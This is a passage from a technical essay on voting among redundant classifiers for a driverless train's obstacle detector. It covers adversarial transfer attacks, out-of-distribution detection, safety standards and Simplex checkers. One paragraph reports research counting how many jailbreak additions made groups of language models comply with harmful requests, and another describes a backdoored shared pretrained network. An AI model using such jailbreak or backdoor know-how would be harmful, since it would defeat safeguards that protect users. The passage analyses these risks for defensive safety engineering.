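Failures overlapped more on tests at the limits of a problem, such as the largest permitted input, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Versions that fail on different tests may therefore still share a misconception,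 and a new input could expose it in all of them.

The study did not include the largest models available, and contest problems are more precisely specified than most real software. The study's estimate for independent failures treats all tests within a problem as equally hard. Some of the missing gain therefore comes from variation in difficulty, which no choice of models can remove if the same tests are hard for every model.

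The same ratio is informative for the other experiments when applied to single inputs. It is 0.18 for Machida's three kinds of digit classifier and 0.24 for his three neural networks. For Knight and Leveson's programs it is about 0.94, because voting removed nearly all of the failures of an average program. But the votes still failed more than thirty times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently. When failures are rare, a high effectiveness can therefore hide a large error in a safety calculation, so a developer also needs to report the joint failure rate.

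## Attacks and unfamiliar inputs that affect all classifiers

Calculations based on test pictures assume that the train will encounter similar pictures by chance. An attacker can instead search for a picture that the classifiers get wrong, which makes joint errors far more frequent than in ordinary tests. Bad weather and new surroundings can also make joint errors more frequent.

### Why one altered picture deceives several models

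An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed to cause a wrong answer. The changes can be too small for a person to notice because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier gives the fallen tree scores of 3.4 for "blocked" and 2.1 for "clear", and changing one pixel by 1 percent of the brightness range moves the gap between the scores by 0.0002. An attacker who changes 10,000 pixels by that amount, each in the direction that narrows the gap, moves it by 2, and the output becomes "clear". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by only about 0.02.

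To find the harmful directions, the attacker calculates the model's gradient, which describes how its error responds to each pixel. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, derive an approximation for how well an alteration made on one model works on another:

rise in the second model's error ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × S.

ε is the size of the alteration, ‖g‖ is the length of the second model's gradient, and S is the similarity of the two gradients. S is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. At 0.5, the alteration has half the effect of one designed for the second model. Models trained on similar data often use the same details of a picture, so an alteration that causes one to misclassify a picture often causes the others to misclassify it too.

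An attacker can change the result of a flat vote by deceiving five of the train's nine classifiers, and that of the two-level vote by deceiving four, if they are suitably placed. The same numbers apply to chance errors. If every unit runs the same three models, the attacker only needs to deceive two of those models.

An attacker who has copies of all the classifiers can search for one alteration that works on a majority of them and test it in advance. Without copies, the attacker can train substitute models, make pictures that those models misclassify, and hope that the real system misclassifies them too (a transfer attack). Using several substitutes helps, and according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), it works consistently well against convolutional networks and less evenly against transformers, a newer type of network.

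Some tests of voting used a weaker attacker than either of these. In *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019), the altered pictures targeted a single model and transferred poorly to a diverse group, but this is little evidence of how the group would perform against an attacker who targets all of it. *CARE* (2024) found that earlier studies disagreed on whether combining classifiers makes a system more robust, and considered the question open.

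The idea that several classifiers are harder to evade than one came partly from spam filters. Biggio, Fumera and Roli gave an early formal argument for it in a paper in the proceedings edited by Okun and Valentini (2008), *Workshop on Supervised and Unsupervised Ensemble Methods and their Applications*. Their classifiers examined different features of a message, so a spammer had to disguise several things at once. The train's nine classifiers, however, all receive the same picture, so adding a lidar would bring the system closer to the spam filter's design than adding a tenth network would.

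### Traffic signs under attack

Machida's group tested voting under attack in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. They trained three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) on the same pictures of German road signs. They used half of the 12,630 test pictures to set the voting weights and the other half to evaluate the system.

The weights depend on how dangerous each network's errors are. An error scores 10 if it could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. It scores 1 if the effect would be minor and 0 if it would be harmless. A network's risk score r is its average over all the pictures, with correct answers counting as 0. Then

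safety score = 1 / (1 + r),

and each network's weight is proportional to 1/r. AlexNet received a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573.

Since EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, it decides every weighted vote that counts only the networks' labels. The other networks can influence the result only if the system weights the networks' scores instead. Without an attack, weighting the scores led to 11 severe errors, compared with 17 for EfficientNetB0 alone. On another random split of the test pictures, the counts were closer, at 14 and 16.

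The researchers then used two attacks to alter the pictures, changing each pixel by at most 0.03 or 0.05. One attack calculated the changes in a single step, and the other refined them over ten steps. The table shows the results for the 0.05 limit. GPT-4o, a large language model, chose the weights in the fourth row.

| System | Right, no attack | Right, one step | Right, ten steps | Severe errors, ten steps |
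|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 92.15% | 41.62% | 614 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.57% | 61.69% | 324 |
| Weighted votes | 98.16% | 97.78% | 60.86% | 64 |
| Weighted votes, GPT-4o's weights | 98.29% | 98.05% | 60.93% | 66 |
| Summed scores | 98.34% | 98.03% | 61.87% | 70 |
| Weighted scores | 98.35% | 98.13% | 62.17% | 48 |

The paper bases its conclusion that voting markedly improves robustness on a comparison with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks. The row for weighted votes is a better baseline because it should equal EfficientNetB0 alone, and the two match on every published measure when there is no attack. Compared with that baseline, weighting the scores added only 1.3 percentage points to the best network's accuracy against the ten-step attack, and the system still misread more than a third of the signs.

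In a separate test of single networks, EfficientNetB0 scores 51.12 percent under the same kind of attack, instead of 60.86 percent. The two tests therefore probably used different altered pictures, and comparing their results would overstate the benefit of voting. The paper does not state which network the researchers used to make the pictures for the voting test, so that test's results may not apply to an attacker who targets the vote.

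Most of the majority vote's severe errors seem to come from its tie rule, which used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed. GPT-4o's weights give the same result as a majority vote whenever two networks agree, and otherwise select EfficientNetB0's answer. If the researchers kept those weights for the attack test, switching from AlexNet to EfficientNetB0 for ties reduced severe errors from 324 to 66. If the train braked whenever there was no majority, the system would not need either network's answer.

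The attack was less effective on a second collection of signs, ArTS. The stronger ten-step attack reduced accuracy with weighted scores from 99.65 to 92.82 percent, and AlexNet's accuracy from 98.55 to 77.86 percent.

### Models trained separately

Andreina and colleagues studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker had only substitute models, on groups of three, five and seven models. In their distributed design, each model learned from its own share of the CIFAR-10 photographs and had its own training settings, such as the learning rate. Some groups also varied the architecture, the optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights) and the schedule for changing the learning rate. They compared this design with ordinary ensembles, in which every model learned from all the training data.

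The table compares ordinary ensembles with groups in which all of these choices varied. Both averaged their models' scores. The last column is the mean over three attacks.

| Group | Models | Right on unaltered pictures | Label unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 3 | 88% | 31% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 5 | 94% | 35% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 7 | 94% | 37% |
| Distributed | 3 | 85% | 66% |
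| Distributed | 5 | 85% | 67% |
| Distributed | 7 | 82% | 73% |

Andreina and colleagues call the last column robust accuracy, but they count an attack as successful only if it changes the label the group assigns. A picture that the group already misclassified therefore counts as robust if the attack leaves its label unchanged. In one design with seven models, the figure was 80 percent under one attack, although the group classified only 79 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

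Across all designs, each extra model raised the robust share by about 2.9 percentage points. Tuning each model's training settings separately was associated with a gain of 34.5 points, while varying the architecture, optimiser or schedule made no statistically significant difference. But the separately tuned models also learned from separate data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the settings.

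The researchers also gave some models more pictures of certain classes than of others. With three models, this lowered accuracy from 87 to 84 percent but barely changed robustness, which went from 60 to 61 percent.

The voting rule had little effect. With three models, counting labels instead of averaging scores lowered accuracy from 86 to 83 percent and robustness from 64 to 62 percent. With seven models, the losses were 2 points and 1 point. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence roughly halved these losses. A designer who uses label votes to keep one overconfident model from dominating the average would therefore lose little protection against this attacker.

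The large gain from separate training did not recur on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. There, the attacks changed only about 5 percent of an ordinary ensemble's labels. Separate tuning improved this by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and label voting made it worse by about 0.6 points, which was significant.

The researchers also measured the gradient similarity S for some groups. It was only 0.02 to 0.03, but the attack still changed about 27 to 34 percent of those groups' labels. The formula describes only the effect of a small first step, so a low S does not prove that a vote is safe.

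### Training models to resist the same alteration

Developers can also train classifiers specifically to be robust. The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes a second approach, making the classifiers in a group dissimilar, for example by giving them unrelated or opposing gradients, so that an altered picture fools only a few of them.

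Li, Guo and colleagues compared several such methods combined with adversarial training in *Learning from Peers* (2025). They altered CIFAR-10 pictures with a 20-step attack and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks.

| Method | What training encourages | Right, unaltered | Right, 20 steps | Right, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Different probabilities for the labels that are not ranked first | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
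| GAL | Less overlap between the alterations that deceive each model | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | Unrelated gradients and smoother responses | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | Reliance on different fragile features | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| CEAT | Extra attention to pictures on which the other models differ | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

Li and colleagues propose a method called CEAT. When training model A, CEAT penalizes it if altering a picture changes its output. The penalty grows with the gap between the probabilities that models B and C give to the altered picture's correct label. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, CEAT multiplies the penalty by e^(5 × 0.6), or about 20. If they are equal, the factor is 1. This suits a vote of three, because A decides the outcome when the other two split. Even so, CEAT classified only about half of the pictures correctly under AutoAttack, and only 28 percent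 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

Some defences that combine several classifiers have done worse in later tests than in their first ones. One of them, ADP, is meant to make small harmful alterations harder to find, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites a retest with more attack steps in which ADP was less robust than researchers had thought. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed attacks against groups of classifiers that process transformed versions of a picture, and found that these groups did not provide the expected protection.

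Gradient masking is a common cause of misleading first results. It happens when a defence makes it hard to calculate which change to an input would cause an error, but doesn't remove the weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking in a defence that had done well against AutoAttack. The CEAT figures also come from standard attacks, so they need to be confirmed with an attack designed specifically for CEAT.

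All these image experiments altered digital files. An attacker beside the track would have to alter the physical scene, and the alteration would have to keep working as the train approached and the light changed. Someone with access to the camera link would not face that difficulty.

### Weather, rare objects and new surroundings

Natural changes can be large and last for hours. A snowstorm, for example, changes almost every pixel in every picture. Such conditions can raise the error rates of all nine classifiers together, as the theory of shared difficulty predicts. A rare object, such as a sofa that has fallen from a lorry at a level crossing, can do the same if none of the training sets included anything like it.

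Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, distinguish three ways in which surroundings can depart from the training data. On a railway, they might look like this:

| Change | Example | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures change, but the correct label for each does not | Snow covers a fallen tree | Classifiers without winter pictures may miss it together |
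| Some labels become more common | A storm brings down many trees | Thresholds based on the old frequency of obstacles are wrong |
| The relation between pictures and labels changes | The operator starts to count deep snow on the rails as an obstacle | Every classifier still follows the old definition |

The last change is the hardest to detect from the votes, because all nine classifiers may agree as often as before on an answer that is no longer correct.

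A rising rate of disagreement can be a sign that conditions have changed, but a low rate is not evidence that the classifiers are right. Suppose the units normally disagree on 2 percent of pictures. In dense fog, every picture is an almost uniform grey, all the classifiers output "clear", and the rate falls to zero. A monitor set to detect only increases would not raise an alarm.

Pitale and colleagues call this failing silently, because an overconfident model gives the rest of the system no warning. They cite a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla did not recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

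Checking against known objects can reveal some silent failures. A train's map contains the positions of signals and stations. If the system cannot find a signal where the map shows one, it probably cannot see a tree there either. This check detects failures caused by fog or a dirty lens, but not a failure limited to an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

### Voting on whether a picture is unfamiliar

A system can also run separate detectors that estimate whether a picture resembles the training data. Pitale and colleagues propose combining three different ones by a vote:

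- A reject class is an extra label that the classifier learns to give to inputs unlike its training data.
- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values. Unusual inputs end up alone after fewer splits than ordinary ones.
- A local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around an input with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours.

They chose these because each gives a separate yes-or-no answer that a simple voter can use. They excluded ordinary confidence scores, which can be high even for an unfamiliar input.

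The vote here counts reports of "unfamiliar", so 1oo3 is the most cautious rule. Suppose each detector misses 10 percent of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 2 percent of familiar ones. If their errors were independent, the results would be:

| Rule for "unfamiliar" | Unfamiliar pictures missed | Familiar pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 2% |
| 1oo3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
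| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Pitale and colleagues recommend 1oo3 where safety comes first and 2oo3 where false alarms are a serious problem. They also suggest training an AI algorithm to choose between the rules, but that algorithm could itself fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The independence assumption is as doubtful for the detectors as it is for the classifiers. In the example design, all three detectors depend on one neural network. One detector is the network's reject-class output, and the other two read its intermediate layers. If the network's early layers turn a snow-covered trunk into nearly the same numbers as ordinary snow, none of the detectors receives the information needed to tell them apart. If half of each detector's misses were pictures that all three miss, the 1oo3 rule would miss about 5 percent of unfamiliar pictures instead of 0.1 percent.

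Pitale and colleagues argue that the detectors are diverse because they use different mathematical formulas, but leave experiments and a detailed study of that diversity to future work. Giving the detectors different inputs would more directly address their reliance on a shared network. An isolation forest can work on the picture itself, and another detector could take its input from a network on a different unit, though both would still depend on the same camera.

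Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would miss some errors, because a classifier can misclassify a familiar kind of picture, especially one near the boundary between two labels. The detector could also flag unfamiliar pictures that the classifier classifies correctly. A train that braked for every unfamiliar picture might be unable to run on a newly built line until the developers had collected pictures there.

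### A shared supplier behind different models

An attacker who can reach the models before installation may be able to fool all of them without altering pictures convincingly. Suppose three companies build the train's classifiers from the same pretrained network, a model already trained on general pictures. If someone has tampered with that network so that a certain mark on an object leads to "clear", the weakness may survive in all three products. A poisoned dataset or a dishonest labelling company could have the same effect. A digital signature on the model file would not help, because it proves only that the file is the one the supplier sent.

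If all of one supplier's classifiers run on a single unit, the other two units can outvote them, as with a family of similar models. This limits the damage only if the suppliers on those units do not use the same pretrained network or data.

Even an honest shared source can make models vulnerable to the same attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this as

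systemic robustness = smallest number of altered inputs that together deceive a chosen share of the models / number of models.

The value is 0.1 if one input deceives all ten models in a group, and 1 if every model needs its own input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly searching for an input that deceives as many of the remaining models as possible, so the true value may be lower.

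They first compared groups of digit classifiers. A group with varied architectures, data and training was substantially more robust by this measure than a group whose members differed only in their random starting weights. The varied group was also more accurate, at 99.2 percent against 98.0 percent, so diversity may not explain the whole difference in robustness.

They then trained 20 varied classifiers on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single "teacher" network. Fooling 85 percent of the classifiers took substantially fewer altered images than before. Each classifier on its own was still about as hard to fool, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the change.

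Language models showed a similar pattern. The researchers counted how many different additions to a harmful request they needed to make every model in a group comply. For eight models from five developers, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after all eight trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied group of six, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Some of the decline may be due to individual models becoming weaker. In a third group, individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent, while systemic robustness, for 85 percent of the models, fell by 15 percent.

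This measure adds up models fooled by different inputs, so it does not directly give the risk of a wrong vote. If three pictures each fooled a different three of the train's nine classifiers, the measure would count all nine as fooled, but no single picture would overturn a flat majority. For a voting system, the developer should instead measure how many classifiers a single picture can fool and which units they run on.

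## What a safety case needs, and when another architecture serves better

Before a train can run without a driver, its operator has to convince a regulator that the obstacle detector is good enough. Operators usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety depends on the use as well as the system, so the same nine classifiers might be acceptable at 40 kilometres per hour on a fenced freight line but not at 120 kilometres per hour on a line with level crossings.

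A safety case splits its main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Part of the train's argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| One broken unit cannot make the train report "clear" | Fault injection, component failure rates, separate power supplies |
| The classifiers seldom miss the same obstacle | Counts of joint errors in each kind of weather and light |
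| The voter stops the train when too few units agree | A test of every combination of inputs |
| The train stays within the stated use | Speed limits, route maps, rules for suspending service |

Engineers have long experience with most of this evidence. The claim about shared misses is difficult to support, and existing standards give little help with it.

### How the standards credit redundancy

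IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and industries such as rail adapt it to their needs. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the strictest level, SIL 4, allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

Under the standard, the credit a design gets for random hardware faults depends on how many dangerous faults it can tolerate. If between 90 and 99 percent of a complex chip's failures are either harmless or detected, the chip can support SIL 2 on its own. A design using such chips can reach SIL 3 if it tolerates one dangerous fault, and SIL 4 if it tolerates two. Three units under a 2oo3 vote tolerate only one, because two faulty units can outvote the third. They tolerate two if any single unit can stop the train.

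The credit for systematic faults is smaller. Two sufficiently independent elements of the same level can together claim one level more than each has alone. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, has levels A to D and lets a designer split a level D requirement between two redundant elements developed to level B, if they are sufficiently independent. Engineers must look for common causes and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other's. For hardware, IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating the shared fraction in the beta-factor model.

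Neither standard explains how to show that two trained models make different mistakes. Both control systematic faults mainly through how people specify, write, review and test software. A reviewer can compare a braking formula with its specification, but no line of a neural network's code describes a snow-covered tree. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle such black-box software, and that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial. SAFEXPLAIN, the European project that runs one detector on several altered pictures, met the same obstacle. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project's work up to March 2024, says that functional safety standards are incompatible with how developers build machine-learning software.

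Engineers commonly read the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as advising against AI even for diagnostics. They therefore tend to place the safety requirement on a conventional monitor that checks the AI.

### What the newer documents on AI add

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that connects IEC 61508 with AI. It contains guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot use it to certify anything. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such documents as a record of accepted professional practice.

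The report covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It sorts AI techniques by whether existing safety standards apply fully, apply with additional measures, or do not apply. The train's classifiers perform the safety function themselves, which is the hardest of these uses to justify with established methods.

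Ladkin objects to the report's description of AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it. According to the report, existing methods can often handle the algorithm. The description does not fit NASA's experiments with a modified F-15, in which a neural network was part of the controller and changed the commands to the control surfaces. It better fits a classifier that outputs "clear" or "blocked". Ladkin argues that a safety analysis of such a model has to establish which queries the system will make and whether the model is accurate on them. On the train, the queries are all the pictures that could be taken along the line, so his requirement again raises the question of testing.

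ISO and IEC planned a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, which supplements ISO 26262 and calls for a safety argument covering an AI component's data, training and operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts machine-learning applications into three levels: systems that assist people, systems that work in a team with them, and more autonomous systems. The March 2024 edition of its concept paper gives guidance for the first two levels and leaves the third for later. A detector that brakes a driverless train would resemble the systems in the third level.

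### Three hundred million hours without a failure

Suppose the operator wants to show by testing alone that the detector makes fewer than 0.00000001 unsafe errors per hour. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of N hours without an error would be about e^(−0.00000001N). For 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower, that chance must be at most 5 percent, so

N ≥ ln(1/0.05) / 0.00000001 ≈ 300 million hours.

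A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would need 34 years to complete 300 million hours. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours. A detector that only just meets the target would almost certainly fail the test. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 300 million hours without an error, its true error rate must be about 28 times lower than the target.

Someone also has to check whether each answer was right. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling enough pictures to test an automated car's perception directly would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

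Independent channels would need far less testing, as the same study's frame counts showed. For the train's target, the figures would be:

| Arrangement | Allowed failures per channel per hour | Failure-free hours per channel |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.00000001 | 300 million |
| Two channels, either can stop the train | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Three channels, 2oo3 vote | 0.000058 | 52,000 |
| Three channels, any one can stop the train | 0.0022 | 1,400 |

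The 2oo3 vote needs more testing per channel than the pair because any of three pairs of channels can defeat it. The table gives 95 percent confidence for each channel separately. Gottschalk and colleagues' method gives 95 percent confidence in both channels of a pair at once by dividing the 5 percent allowance between them, which raises the requirement from 30,000 to about 37,000 hours per channel.

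In these figures, each hour is one trial, so two channels count as failing together if both fail at any time within the same hour. This assumption is cautious when failures last only seconds. With one-minute trials and independent channels, the calculated rate of joint failure would be about 60 times lower.

#### Testing for independence

If channel A fails once in 10,000 hours, channel B must fail during no more than one in 10,000 of A's failures to reach the target. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 failures of A during which B works. Collecting them takes 30,000 × 10,000 hours, or 300 million hours again.

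This agrees with Gottschalk and colleagues' result for correlations. The correlation here must be no larger than about 0.0001. The uncertainty of a correlation estimated from N trials is about 1/√N, so the test needs roughly (1.96/0.0001)² hours, or 384 million. Gottschalk and colleagues use the multiplier for a one-sided test, which gives about 270 million hours. Either way, the shortcut saves no testing unless the evidence for independence comes from something other than ordinary operation.

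#### Evidence from difficult cases

A weaker claim needs much less testing. If B works during 300 failures of A, then with 95 percent confidence B fails during at most 1 percent of A's failures. The joint failure rate is then at most about 0.000001 per hour, which is a hundredth of A's rate but still a hundred times the target. Collecting 300 failures at A's normal failure rate would take three million hours.

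Engineers can collect A's misses faster by creating difficult inputs. They can place partly hidden objects on a test track at dusk, spray the lens with dirty water, or vary the weather in a simulator. Every picture that A misses then becomes a test of B. The result applies to operation only if the staged failures resemble those on the line. If most staged misses involve darkness but most real ones involve snow, B's success in the dark is little evidence that it will catch what A misses in operation.

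When sensors are physically different, a safety case can rule out known shared causes of failure one at a time, without a vast test. Darkness can disable a camera but not a lidar. Mud on the train cannot affect a radar beside a level crossing, which has its own lens, power supply and angle of view. This reasoning does not cover causes that nobody has thought of.

The operator can also narrow the stated use, for example by suspending the service in heavy snow. This removes many of the pictures on which the channels are most likely to fail together, but it costs revenue and works only if staff or instruments detect heavy snow in time.

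### Mobileye's argument for separate subsystems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published an argument for redundancy that does not require full independence. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua assume that two subsystems are approximately independent in one direction:

chance that both fail ≤ c × chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails.

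Perfect independence would make c equal to 1. If c is a small number such as 5, testing each subsystem separately still saves an enormous amount of driving. Mobileye accordingly designed its self-driving system with one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar.

The argument separates missed objects from false ones. Snow can affect both a camera and a lidar, but the camera may miss a car while the lidar reports an object that does not exist. A condition that affects both sensors therefore does not necessarily make them miss the same car.

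All of this depends on c. For Machida's neural network and random forest on handwritten digits, c was about 26. If the correlation stays fixed, c grows as the subsystems improve, because c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. With a correlation of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.0001 per hour, c is about 101. Showing that c is close to 1 at such low failure rates requires the same joint evidence as before. The physical differences between the sensors are a good reason to expect a low c, but they do not determine its value.

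### A simple checker beside a complex detector

Instead of several classifiers with equal votes, a designer can use one powerful detector and a simpler component that checks it. The checker only needs to catch the detector's dangerous mistakes, and because it is simpler, engineers may be able to prove what it can do.

Perception Simplex is a design of this kind for cars. Its checker groups lidar measurements into solid objects using a conventional algorithm. Mathematical analysis shows that the algorithm will find an object of height y at distance x if

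y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If the main detector misses an object that the checker finds in the car's way, the checker stops the car.

The guarantee limits the speed, because the vehicle must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres. The checker would be certain to find an object 0.7 metres high at 50 metres, but at 500 metres the object would have to be 5.2 metres high. A train that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at about 25 kilometres per hour or less. Such a checker might suit a freight yard, but on the main line it could not guarantee finding a fallen tree trunk early enough for the train to stop.

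#### Letting the checker use the detector's output

A checker that stops the car for every nearby object causes many needless stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends the design by letting information pass in both directions. When the checker finds a missed obstacle, it sends the location to the planning software, which can propose a new path. The car follows the new path only if the checker confirms that it is safe, and otherwise brakes. The checker can also use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries to ignore objects that are not in the car's way.

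Safety engineers normally forbid a checker to rely on unproven output. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the function producing that output and the detector being checked do not depend on each other's output. They prohibit the checker from using the output of an earlier processing step that feeds the detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the checker.

Their fault model shows the risk of having the checker reuse the lane estimate. When the lane estimate and the obstacle detector are both wrong, f₁ is the chance that the bad lane estimate alone causes unsafe driving, f₂ is the chance that the missed obstacle alone does, and f₃ is the chance that the bad lane estimate misleads the checker. The last column uses invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively.

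| Design | Chance of unsafe driving when both are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 91% |
| Ordinary checker | f₁ | 10% |
| Checker that uses the lane estimate | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 50.5% |

Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee, which covers only a failure of the obstacle detector. They argue that a car with a wrong lane estimate is in danger anyway. Their proof also assumes that every obstacle is stationary and every sensor works.

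However, their definition counts two outputs as independent if neither feeds the other, even if the outputs' errors are correlated. In their test system, the lane estimate and the obstacle detections meet this definition, but one neural network produces both from the same camera and lidar data, so snow on the road could spoil both at once. A train would have the same problem if its checker used a learned estimate of the track's position. If that estimate were wrong, the checker could treat a fallen tree on the rails as lying beside them and ignore it.

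The tests in the CARLA driving simulator used ten runs per design and situation. The researchers made the learned system ignore a parked obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ordinary checker | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Checker that uses the lane estimate | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

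Using the lane estimate removed most of the needless stops. None of the ten runs had a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The replayed actions created a fault that could not affect the checker, so the tests show that the checker works when only the detector fails. They do not measure how often both would fail. The driving network could not accept the checker's suggestions, so the researchers tested that connection in another simulator, where 29 of 39 runs reached their destination.

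### Recovery blocks

A voting system runs every version on every input. A recovery block, a method that Brian Randell developed for ordinary software, runs a primary program first and applies an acceptance test to its result. It runs another program only if the result fails the test. The test for a sorting program can simply check that the list is in order, but no equally simple test shows that a track is clear.

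In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida use agreement between two fast convolutional networks as the acceptance test. If both networks give an image the same label, the system outputs that label. Otherwise, it runs a slower transformer, which either decides alone or casts the deciding vote.

With only two labels, both variants give the same outputs as a majority vote among the three models. When the first two agree, they form a majority, and when they disagree, the third decides. With more labels, the voting variant still matches the majority vote. The variant in which the transformer decides alone differs only when all three labels differ, because it outputs the transformer's label instead of abstaining. Replacing the vote with this kind of recovery block therefore saves computation but gives no extra protection against shared errors.

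The savings can be estimated from the models' separate results on the CIFAR-10 photographs. BiT takes 4.0 milliseconds, ResNet 4.1 and the transformer ViT 7.6. BiT misclassifies 3.3 percent of pictures and ResNet 2.8 percent, so they disagree on at most 6.1 percent.

| Design | One processor, average | One processor, longest | A processor per model, longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15.8 ms | 15.8 ms | 7.6 ms |
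| Recovery block | at most 8.6 ms | 15.8 ms | 11.7 ms |

These figures are sums of the single-model times and leave out comparison time. They agree with Afrin and Machida's finding that the recovery block responds faster. But a safety system must meet every deadline, and on separate processors the recovery block's longest delay exceeds the vote's because the transformer starts late. Disagreements also become more common in bad weather, so the detector would slow down when early warning matters most.

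Afrin and Machida report that BiT, ResNet and ViT together were the most reliable of all their combinations. On CIFAR-100, this combination classified 93.7 percent of images correctly, against 91.8 percent for ViT alone. They also claim an improvement on CIFAR-10, but their figures are 98.67 percent for the combination and 98.69 percent for ViT alone.

### Fallback controllers

A checker only detects a problem, so the vehicle also needs a way to reach safety. In Lui Sha's original Simplex design, a simple controller with proven behaviour takes over from a complex one. It must take over while it can still keep the system safe. A train, for example, must start braking before the distance to an obstacle falls below its braking distance. If the monitor reacts later than that, even a perfect fallback cannot prevent a collision.

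A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates the risk of removing a separate fallback. An experimental Uber car hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. As Ladkin recounts, the car's sensors had detected her, but the system kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. Uber's system had replaced Volvo's built-in automatic braking, and it braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A fallback that stops for any solid object ahead does not need to distinguish a bicycle from a pedestrian.

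Some fallback designs have no checker and rely on the main controller to stop responding when it fails, but a classifier that makes a mistake normally keeps responding.

Every design discussed here assumes that certain parts will not fail together:

| Design | Parts that must not fail together |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Any classifiers that could form a wrong majority |
| Separate sensor subsystems | The camera subsystem and the radar and lidar subsystem |
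| Detector with a proven checker | The detector and the checker, on the same obstacle |
| Synergistic Simplex | As above, and also the obstacle detector and the lane estimate |
| Recovery block with an agreement test | The two primary models, with the same wrong label |
| Fallback controller | The main controller and the monitor, fallback or brakes |

The assumption behind the proven checker has the best support, because engineers can state in advance which objects it will find. Where no provable method can find obstacles at the required distance, voting among different detectors may reduce errors, but engineers have to measure the benefit. A design can use voting for distant objects and a proven checker for near ones.

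### What the computers and the development cost

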